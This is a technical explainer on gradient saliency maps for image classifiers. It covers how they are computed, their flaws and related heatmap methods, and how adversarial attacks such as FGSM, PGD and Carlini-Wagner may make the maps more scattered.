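# Gradient saliency maps of image classifiers and how adversarial attacks scatter them

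## Image classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A gradient saliency map is a heatmap that shows how strongly a small change to each pixel of an image would change a classifier's score for some class, such as "golden retriever". Researchers use these maps as a rough guide to which parts of the image the classifier's output depends on. Attackers use closely related derivatives to alter an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, often with a change too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Several studies report that the bright pixels in its saliency map are spread more widely than those in the original image's map.

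### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes in a colour image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest step 1/255, or about 0.004. Two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, are common in this literature. ImageNet classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 classes and typically take in images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

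The classifier, nearly always a neural network, turns this array into one number per class. That number is the class score, also called the logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Scores can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Writing $S_c$ for the score of class $c$:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

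The probability a classifier gives one class depends on the scores of all the classes. Scores of 5, 3 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. If the second score falls from 3 to 1 and the others stay the same, the first class's probability rises to 98%. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which gave the saliency map its usual form, used raw scores rather than probabilities to generate images that fit a chosen class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' scores. The paper's saliency maps also use the raw score.

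### The gradient as a list of sensitivities

The input gradient of a class score is a list of derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 input numbers, which give the value of each colour channel at each pixel. Each derivative is the ratio of the change in the score to a vanishingly small change in that input number. It is positive if raising the number slightly raises the score and negative if doing so lowers it, and its magnitude measures how sensitive the score is to that number.

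Measuring the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take 150,528 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. A network is a chain of simple layers whose derivatives are easy to write down, and backpropagation uses the chain rule to multiply them together, starting at the score and working back to the pixels. Engineers use the same procedure in training to find out how to adjust the network's weights, but for a saliency map or an attack they keep the weights fixed and calculate how changes to the image would affect the score.

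Simonyan and colleagues motivate the map with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. Its gradient is just the list of weights, and it is the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear overall, but close to a given image $x$ a linear formula approximates it:

$$S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the image and $g$ is the input gradient at $x$. The word "close" matters because even a small change to the image may give quite a different gradient, so a map of the altered image measures the gradient at a new point.

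Most attacks differentiate a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, where the map differentiates a score. The usual loss for an image with true class $y$ is the cross-entropy, $J = -\log P_y$. Substituting the softmax formula and differentiating gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_y$$

so the loss gradient is a blend of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities, minus the gradient for the true class. An attack and a saliency map therefore draw on the same ingredients without being the same picture.

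### What counts as a small change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In their example, which became the standard illustration, GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation invisible to the eye, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces these figures. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

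*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three common definitions of a "small" change to an image. A change can be small by one definition and large by another. The table compares turning one black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 image with shifting every number in the image by 8/255, both on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Limit | What it measures | One pixel, black to white | Every number shifted by 8/255 |
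|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | how many pixels change | 1 | 1,024 |
| $L_2$ | total change: square root of the summed squares | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| $L_\infty$ | the largest change to any single number | 1 | 0.031 |

The two perturbations are almost the same size by the $L_2$ measure. The single-pixel change is about a thousand times smaller by $L_0$ and about thirty times larger by $L_\infty$. An attacker under an $L_\infty$ limit will tend to produce a dense perturbation, which changes nearly every pixel slightly. An $L_0$ limit forces a localised perturbation, which changes a few pixels and may change them a lot. An adversarial patch, a conspicuous sticker-like square, is also localised. None of the three measures accurately captures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and because earlier work used them.

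### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\varepsilon$ is the $L_\infty$ limit. Each input number goes up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. The sign function throws away the size of the gradient, so a patch of background with a tiny gradient moves as far as the panda's face.

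According to the same paper, such a faint change can have a large effect because its effects on the individual inputs add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For an ImageNet-sized input and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255, the shift is roughly $590m$, although no pixel value changes by more than one 8-bit step. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. Values of $\varepsilon$ from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same pixel scale. The panda image used 0.007, which was the smallest 8-bit step after GoogLeNet's own conversion of the pixels.

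Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The operator $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the allowed limit whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Researchers have since largely treated PGD as close to the best gradient-only attack, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still describes FGSM as the low-compute baseline and PGD as the stronger reference.

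In targeted gradient ascent, the attacker picks a wrong class, repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the network's score for that class, and stops when the prediction flips. The image therefore ends up just past the decision boundary, the set of images at which the classifier switches from one class to another. *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, by Yap, Xu and Prabhu, uses this attack alongside FGSM.

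The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round: instead of doing the most damage within a fixed limit, it looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where the first term is the size of the perturbation under the chosen norm. In the basic setting, the second term is positive until the target class has the highest score and zero from then on. A search finds a suitable value for the constant $c$. There is also an optional margin, for attackers who want a confident mistake and not a bare one. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and it succeeded on every image they tried. They also found that $f$ worked much better built from class scores than from the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had favoured.

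All of these attacks need the gradient, and so need access to the network's internals or to a substitute network similar enough for the attack to carry over. The one-pixel attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) needs only the output probabilities. It starts with 400 random candidates, each a pixel position and a colour, and improves them over up to 100 rounds of differential evolution. Each round combines old candidates into new ones and keeps the better of each parent and child. By changing a single pixel, the attack fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of images and an ImageNet network on 16.04%. The abstract's higher figure of 68.36% comes from a version of CIFAR-10 whose images already contained distortions. The attack fails on most undistorted images, but that is little reassurance when it changes only one pixel in 51,529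 on the ImageNet network.

Defences have improved, but attacks still reduce accuracy considerably. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on adversarial examples, and the usual test is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the most robust of 98 publicly listed models classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even with half that limit. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four strong adversarially trained classifiers, which score 71.0% to 79.7% on clean images and 42.2% to 62.3% under attack at 4/255.

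### "Saliency" and "attention"

"Saliency" has an older meaning in computer vision that concerns where people look and has nothing to do with a classifier's gradient. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) compared each location in a scene with its surroundings in colour, intensity and orientation, and combined 42 such comparison maps into a single map of how much each location stands out. Their model contains no classifier, and an orange telephone box scores highly because it is orange and its surroundings are not. They also noted that one of their main results does not necessarily mean that the model's path across an image matches people's eye movements.

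Later researchers trained networks on recorded data to predict where people look, and some of that work is easy to confuse with work on gradient saliency. *MediaEval 2019* (2019) describes an FGSM attack that uses a "saliency map", but that map predicts where people will look, and the attack uses it to keep the perturbation away from those places. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) describes attacks on a network that outputs a saliency map and makes no class prediction, so the attack changes the map directly.

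A gradient saliency map is computed for a particular classifier, image and class. Each pixel's value is the largest absolute input gradient across its three colour channels. The map for the same image can change if a different class is chosen. A pixel that is bright on the map may not stand out to a person looking at the image.

In its technical sense, "attention" is a mechanism inside certain networks. A transformer cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The attention weights are the proportions in that mixture, and the network computes them as it classifies the image, without differentiation. Two of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues chose are transformers. The other two are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and have no attention weights.

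Papers on attacked images often use "attention" to mean a saliency map. The clearest example is *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021). Its classifier is a ResNet, a convolutional network with no attention weights. The paper examines gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap that combines a layer's internal activity with gradients. It also introduces the gradient maps with Itti's definition of conspicuity, which mixes two meanings of "saliency" in one paragraph. The loose use of "attention" is harmless if readers know that, in this literature, "the network's attention shifted" usually means the large gradients are now in a different part of the image.

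Yap and colleagues write that the saliency map of an unattacked image "focuses on the core subjects", while under attack it "generally attends to wider, less focused regions". In terms of gradients, their claim is that the pixels to which the class score is most sensitive lie mostly on the subject of a clean image, and that an adversarial perturbation scatters them.

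## From class score to heatmap

Researchers used gradients to explain individual predictions before they applied the method to deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a class probability with respect to the inputs, evaluated at the example being explained. In one demonstration, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by the measurements of its petals and sepals. The explanation vectors for the two other species point in opposite directions along petal size, because one has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. A ranking of the measurements over the whole dataset would show that petal size matters, but not that its effect differs between the two species.

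Simonyan and colleagues, who cite this work as a forerunner, applied the idea to a convolutional network with 1,000 classes. They differentiated the class score instead of the probability, dropped the gradient's sign, and merged the three colour channels into one value per pixel. Each change affects what the heatmap means.

### The derivation

Write the image as one long vector $I$. For a linear classifier, with score $S_c(I) = w_c \cdot I + b_c$, the size of each weight in $w_c$ gives the importance of the matching input number. For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues take the weights from the linear approximation near a particular image $I_0$, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

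$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w \cdot (I - I_0) = w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The constant $b$ collects the terms that do not depend on $I$, and $w$ is the input gradient at $I_0$. The saliency map $M$ then takes, for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{(i,j,k)} \right|$$

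A grey-scale image has one channel, so its map is just the absolute gradient.

Simonyan and colleagues also describe the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. They expect such pixels to lie on the object, but that is a separate, empirical claim that does not follow from the derivation. The Taylor expansion holds equally well for a network whose score is most sensitive to the sky behind a bird.

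In practice the whole computation is short:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the intermediate values.
2. Choose the explained class $c$. At the layer of class scores, put a 1 in the place of class $c$ and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Backpropagate from there to the pixels.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
5. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three channel values. For a 224 × 224 image this leaves 50,176 numbers.
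6. Scale them for display.

Lecture notes, such as Solberg's *Network visualizaton and adverserial fooling* (2019), often describe step 2 as zeroing the gradients of the other classes. This description can mislead, because the zeros only select which output to differentiate and do not remove from the map whatever class $c$ has in common with the other classes.

### The backward pass

In step 3, three rules cover most layers of a classic convolutional network. In a convolution, each output is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of inputs. Each input therefore feeds several outputs, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by the connecting weight. This sum is itself a convolution, with the kernel (the small grid of weights) flipped. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the backward pass, the gradient passes unchanged wherever the ReLU's input was positive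 and becomes zero everywhere else. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the backward pass gives the whole gradient to that value's position and none to its neighbours.

A toy network illustrates all three. Its input is a row of four grey pixels. The convolution is a crude edge detector that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from the pixel. The three results pass through a ReLU and are then max-pooled together, and the class score is half the pooled value. In the table, the forward values run from top to bottom and the gradients from bottom to top.

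| Stage | Forward values | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, +0.5, −0.5 |
| After convolution | −2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| After ReLU | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| After max-pooling | 2 | 0.5 |
| Class score | 1 | 1 |

The saliency map takes the absolute values of the top row, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. Raising the third pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05, as the map implies. The second pixel is the brightest in the image but is dark on the map, because max-pooling selected a stronger edge than the one beside it. The map is valid only for small changes to the image. If the second pixel rises from 3 to above 4, max-pooling selects its edge instead, and the gradient jumps to the second and third pixels. A deep network has many such switches, and their settings vary from image to image.

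### Three colour channels, one value

Suppose a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are +0.2, −0.7 and +0.1. The map value is 0.7 because the score is most sensitive to green, although more green would lower the score. Taking the maximum without first taking absolute values would give 0.2 instead, and would give a negative number for a pixel with three negative derivatives. This mistake is easy to make from a summary such as Solberg's slides, which list the maximum over channels but leave out the absolute value. A homework sheet from the University of Michigan's *EECS 442 Computer Vision* (2021) gives both steps in the right order.

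The maximum is itself a choice, and other ways of merging the channels can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Take pixel A with absolute derivatives (0.7, 0, 0) and pixel B with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5):

| Rule for merging channels | Pixel A | Pixel B | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.7 | 1.5 | B |
| $L_2$ norm | 0.7 | 0.87 | B |

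All three rules are defensible. Each gives the largest change in the score, to first order, that a small change in the pixel's colour could cause, but under a different limit on the colour change. The maximum applies when the amounts of change in the three channels must add up to a fixed total. The $L_2$ norm applies when the Euclidean distance in colour is fixed. The sum applies when each channel is limited separately, as in FGSM and PGD, so a map built to match those attacks would use the sum. The usual maximum is a convention that Simonyan and colleagues set.

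Papers do not always follow the convention they cite. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) summed over the channels in their own pictures and described Simonyan and colleagues as using the two-norm, although the original formula takes the maximum. It is worth checking that two studies use the term "saliency maps" for the same quantity before comparing how spread out their maps are.

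### Other choices that change the picture

The choice of which class to explain matters most for attacked images. Simonyan and colleagues drew maps for the class with the highest score, whereas the Michigan assignment uses the correct class. These are the same class when the classifier labels a photograph correctly. They differ when an attack makes it label the panda a gibbon, and the altered image then has both a panda map and a gibbon map. Comparing the clean image's panda map with the attacked image's gibbon map changes both the image and the class, so either could explain a difference between the maps.

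In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) state that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes are nearly identical, which would make this choice less important. Their example, a pair of pictures for a cat and a dog in one photograph, comes from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that behaves differently from the plain one, so it is weak evidence about ordinary saliency maps.

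Differentiating the probability in place of the score gives another map again:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \left( \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k \right)$$

The bracket is the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class $c$. Apart from sign, a probability map and a loss map therefore differ only by the factor $P_c$, which is the same for every pixel and disappears when the map is scaled for display. A score map differs from both because it lacks the subtracted average. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter on these methods, introduces the technique as the gradient of the loss but uses the gradient of the class score in its numbered recipe, as if the two were interchangeable.

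Another practical drawback of the probability gradient is that it is close to zero everywhere when the classifier is nearly certain, because $P_c$ is then close to 1 and the bracket almost cancels. The score gradient does not shrink for this reason. Simonyan and colleagues do not make this argument for saliency maps, but when they generated images by maximising the probability instead of the score, they found the results "not visually prominent".

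For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues cropped and mirrored each photograph to make ten sub-images, computed a map for each, and averaged the ten. A map from a single backward pass is likely to look grainier. SmoothGrad, a later method, averages maps from copies of the image with random noise added. The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters here too, because derivatives of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.5.

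The last choice is how to scale the map. Dividing by the largest value puts every pixel between 0 and 1 and erases the overall size of the gradient, so a network with ten times the sensitivity at every pixel produces the same picture. This scaling also makes the brightness of every pixel depend on the largest one. If one pixel has the value 10 and the rest have 1, the rest appear at 10% brightness. Capping the outlier at 2 before dividing raises them to 50%, which makes the picture look much more scattered even though the classifier hasn't changed. Comparing a clean map with an attacked one therefore means little unless both use the same scaling.

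### A part of the map that no prediction depends on

There is a deeper objection to using class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a simple property of the softmax. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every class score:

$$\tilde{S}_c(I) = S_c(I) + g(I) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

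The probabilities stay exactly as they were, because the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every class score $S_c$ changes each score's gradient to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, but leaves the network's predictions and confidence unchanged on every possible image. If $g$ is 1,000 times the red value of the top-left pixel, every saliency map will show a bright dot in the top-left corner, regardless of the photograph or class. A more elaborate $g$ could produce almost any pattern.

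Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and they advise practitioners to avoid interpretability tools built on score gradients. The argument is mathematically sound, but it is less clear how far it undermines maps of ordinary networks, since nobody adds such a $g$ on purpose. Training could still leave some shared component in the scores, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities. Yet the maps of ordinary networks have recognisable structure, which Srinivas and Fleuret regard as the real puzzle.

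An attack that follows the loss gradient is unaffected by $g$, because $\nabla g$ cancels in that gradient, but the saliency map includes $\nabla g$. So an attacked image's map could in principle become more scattered because the shared part of the gradient changed, which would not explain why the prediction changed.

One remedy is to subtract from each class's gradient the average over all classes, which removes anything the classes share. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the equivalent step for the last layer of their own method. Suppose there are three classes, and the derivatives of their scores with respect to one input number are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The ordinary map for the first class shows 0.9, a strong sensitivity. Subtracting the average of 0.8 leaves 0.1, which better reflects how much this number can change the first class's score relative to the others. Simonyan and colleagues'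 method does not include this step.

Switching to the loss gradient also removes $g$, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients are not fully reliable either. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss, such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ for one input number $x$, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. Two networks that behave almost identically can therefore have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add that for confidently classified images the loss gradient is so close to zero that noise left over from training can dominate it.

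### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a perfectly reliable gradient does not measure how much a pixel contributed to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds \$1.05 to the final capital in the first investment and \$10 in the second. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes more of the final capital, \$105,000 compared with \$10,000. (The paper prints \$1,000 for the second contribution, but its total of \$115,000 requires \$10,000.) A saliency map shows sensitivities, but people often read it as showing contributions.

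The gap is wider in nonlinear networks. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. A dark pixel on a saliency map may therefore be irrelevant, or it may belong to a feature so clearly present that small changes to it don't affect the output.

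Taking the absolute value also discards the gradient's sign. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods because, without the sign, the maps don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. But the sign of the raw gradient would not be enough to tell them apart. In the toy network, the fourth pixel has a derivative of −0.5, so brightening it would lower the score. The pixel still supports the class, because it is black and forms the dark half of the edge that the network detects.

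Sensitivity is often the more useful quantity for studying attacks, because an attacker wants to know which small changes would move the output. Ancona and colleagues name adversarial perturbations as a practical application of this kind of local measure. A scattered map shows only that small changes to the background would now have a comparatively large effect on the score, not that the network based its decision on the background.

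### Related heatmaps

Several other methods use gradients to make heatmaps, and papers on adversarial examples often show them alongside saliency maps or in place of them.

**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the input number and keeps the sign:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the investments, it gives the correct values, \$105,000 and \$10,000. On images it tends to look sharper than the plain gradient, but Ancona and colleagues point out that some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. It also assigns zero to any pixel whose value is zero. In the toy network it produces 0, 0, 1, 0, so the black pixel gets 0 even though raising its value to 2 would halve the score.

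**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image $x$:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For the flat function above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The values for all the inputs always add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually brings the sum within 5% of that difference.

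Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with no signal in it at all. They note that a low score is not enough, since an attacker can perturb a photograph until its score for a given class is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

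**Guided backpropagation** changes the rule for ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built it by combining ordinary backpropagation with the rule from an earlier visualisation method, DeconvNet. Suppose three ReLUs had forward inputs of 2, −1 and 3, and the gradients arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1 and −0.5:

| Method | Lets the gradient through where | Result |
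|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | the forward input is positive | 0.4, 0, −0.5 |
| DeconvNet | the arriving gradient is positive | 0.4, 1.1, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | 0.4, 0, 0 |

The pictures are cleaner, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. Its values do not predict how the score would respond to a small change in a pixel.

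**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, $A^1, A^2$ and so on, each recording where in the image some learned feature is active. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each of the $Z$ positions in a feature map to get one weight per map, then add up the weighted maps and discard negative totals:

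$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \right)$$

For the VGG network, Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. On a 224 × 224 image each cell covers 256 pixels, so Grad-CAM cannot show the fine speckle that makes a gradient saliency map look scattered. Grad-CAM also combines how active a feature is with how much the score depends on it, whereas a saliency map uses only the gradient. Shifts in Grad-CAM maps under attack are therefore not enough to show that saliency maps scatter.

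Gradient maps and Grad-CAM can disagree on an ordinary photograph. *Saliency Maps* shows a picture of a dog next to a book, which a VGG network labels "greyhound" with 35% probability. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book.

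## Why clean maps gather on the subject, and how far

Most of the bright pixels in a saliency map should arguably fall on the subject. Training raises the "dog" score on photographs of dogs and lowers it on other photographs. Ears and fur appear mainly in the dog photographs, so their effects on the weights accumulate, while grass appears in both groups and its effects largely cancel. The trained network therefore has filters for dog parts that feed the dog score. ReLUs block the gradient wherever a filter is inactive, so an ear filter sends gradient back to the ears and none to the sky.

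Clean maps don't always gather on the subject. Grass appears with cows more often than with sofas, so a network can gain accuracy by using it. Filters for simple edges respond all over an image, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues show in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that the maps of a network with a single convolutional layer mostly capture edges. The object's own pixels can also be dark if the score has levelled off.

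### Finding objects with a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants make up to five guesses per photograph, each a class and a box around the object. Their network had learned from image labels alone, without any boxes, an approach called weakly supervised localisation. For each of its five highest-scoring classes, they did the following:

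1. Compute the saliency map.
2. Take the pixels above the map's 95% quantile as a sample of the object's colours. In a 224 × 224 image these are the brightest 2,500 or so.
3. Take the pixels below the 30% quantile as a sample of the background's colours.
4. Run GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by matching pixels to the two colour samples while keeping similar neighbours together.
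5. Keep the largest connected piece of foreground and draw a box around it.

The method failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on boxes. It beat the group's entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0% despite training on boxes. Some of the 46.4% comes from wrong classes, because a guess needs both the right class and a well-placed box. On a separate set of images, the network's five best guesses missed the right class 17.7% of the time, which suggests that bad boxes account for somewhat under 30 points.

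Simonyan and colleagues needed the colour step because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. If a dog's face is bright in the map and its body is dark, a box around the bright pixels contains only the face, but colour matching can extend the region to the body. The result is therefore good evidence that the brightest 5% of pixels fall on the object often enough to sample its colours, but much weaker evidence that the background is dark, since step 5 discards stray patches of foreground.

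### Why the maps are grainy

Even a map that gathers on the subject looks speckled up close. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call the match between raw gradient maps and the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". The specks might mark pixels the network uses, or they might be a by-product of taking derivatives.

Researchers tracked the three derivatives of one pixel in a photograph, one per color channel, as they added slight random noise to the whole image. The derivatives swung widely, even though the photograph looked the same and the network still classified it correctly. A saliency map records the derivatives for one exact image, so a slightly different image would give different specks.

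The SmoothGrad method averages over many such points:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, and each $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. This is roughly what independent fluctuations would produce, since averaging 50 copies shrinks them about sevenfold and averaging 100 shrinks them only tenfold. They compared the maps by eye, on 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still applies the recipe, to a related kind of map, with about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20%.

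Papers disagree about what the average represents. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, if the maps keep their signs, the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose score is the average over noisy versions of the image. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) rejects the idea that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient and describes the result as the plain map plus a series of higher-order derivatives. For a smooth score, the two descriptions are equivalent. But a score built only from ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so its higher derivatives are zero except where the pieces meet. The smoothing account is better for such networks because the series adds nothing to the plain map.

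Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain why small fluctuations can dominate a gradient: differentiation multiplies each ripple in the network's output by its frequency, as it did with the tiny ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret added to the loss. (The frequency here describes how the output varies with a pixel's value, not a pattern across the image.) Adding noise suppresses the fastest ripples. When SmoothGrad averages squared gradients, the two effects together give each frequency $\omega$ the weight

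$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

which peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$. Doubling the noise therefore halves the frequency that contributes most to the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that maps of the same image at different noise levels can contradict each other, so a cleaner-looking map is not necessarily a more accurate one.

Gradients jump partly because a deep network has many ReLUs that switch on or off. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) treats the gradient as a sum over all paths through the network. A path is open, and counts toward the sum, only if every ReLU along it is on. The paper assumes that, for two typical inputs, half the ReLUs in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of the first input's open paths that are also open for the second. After $L$ layers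 the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about one in a thousand for ten layers.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have skip connections that carry signals past some layers, and their gradients shatter far less. With a standard rescaling of each layer's values, the predicted correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and is still 0.1 at 100 layers. The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen with training. Two nearly identical photographs also share many more open paths than a typical pair, so the formula does not predict how grainy a trained classifier's map will be.

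Max-pooling adds its own regular pattern because it passes the gradient to only one position in each neighbourhood. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet-50. The amount jumped at each max-pooling layer, even in an untrained copy, so this part of the grain comes from the network's design rather than its training. Average pooling, which shares the gradient equally, produced much less fine detail. Strides, where a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, can create similar patterns.

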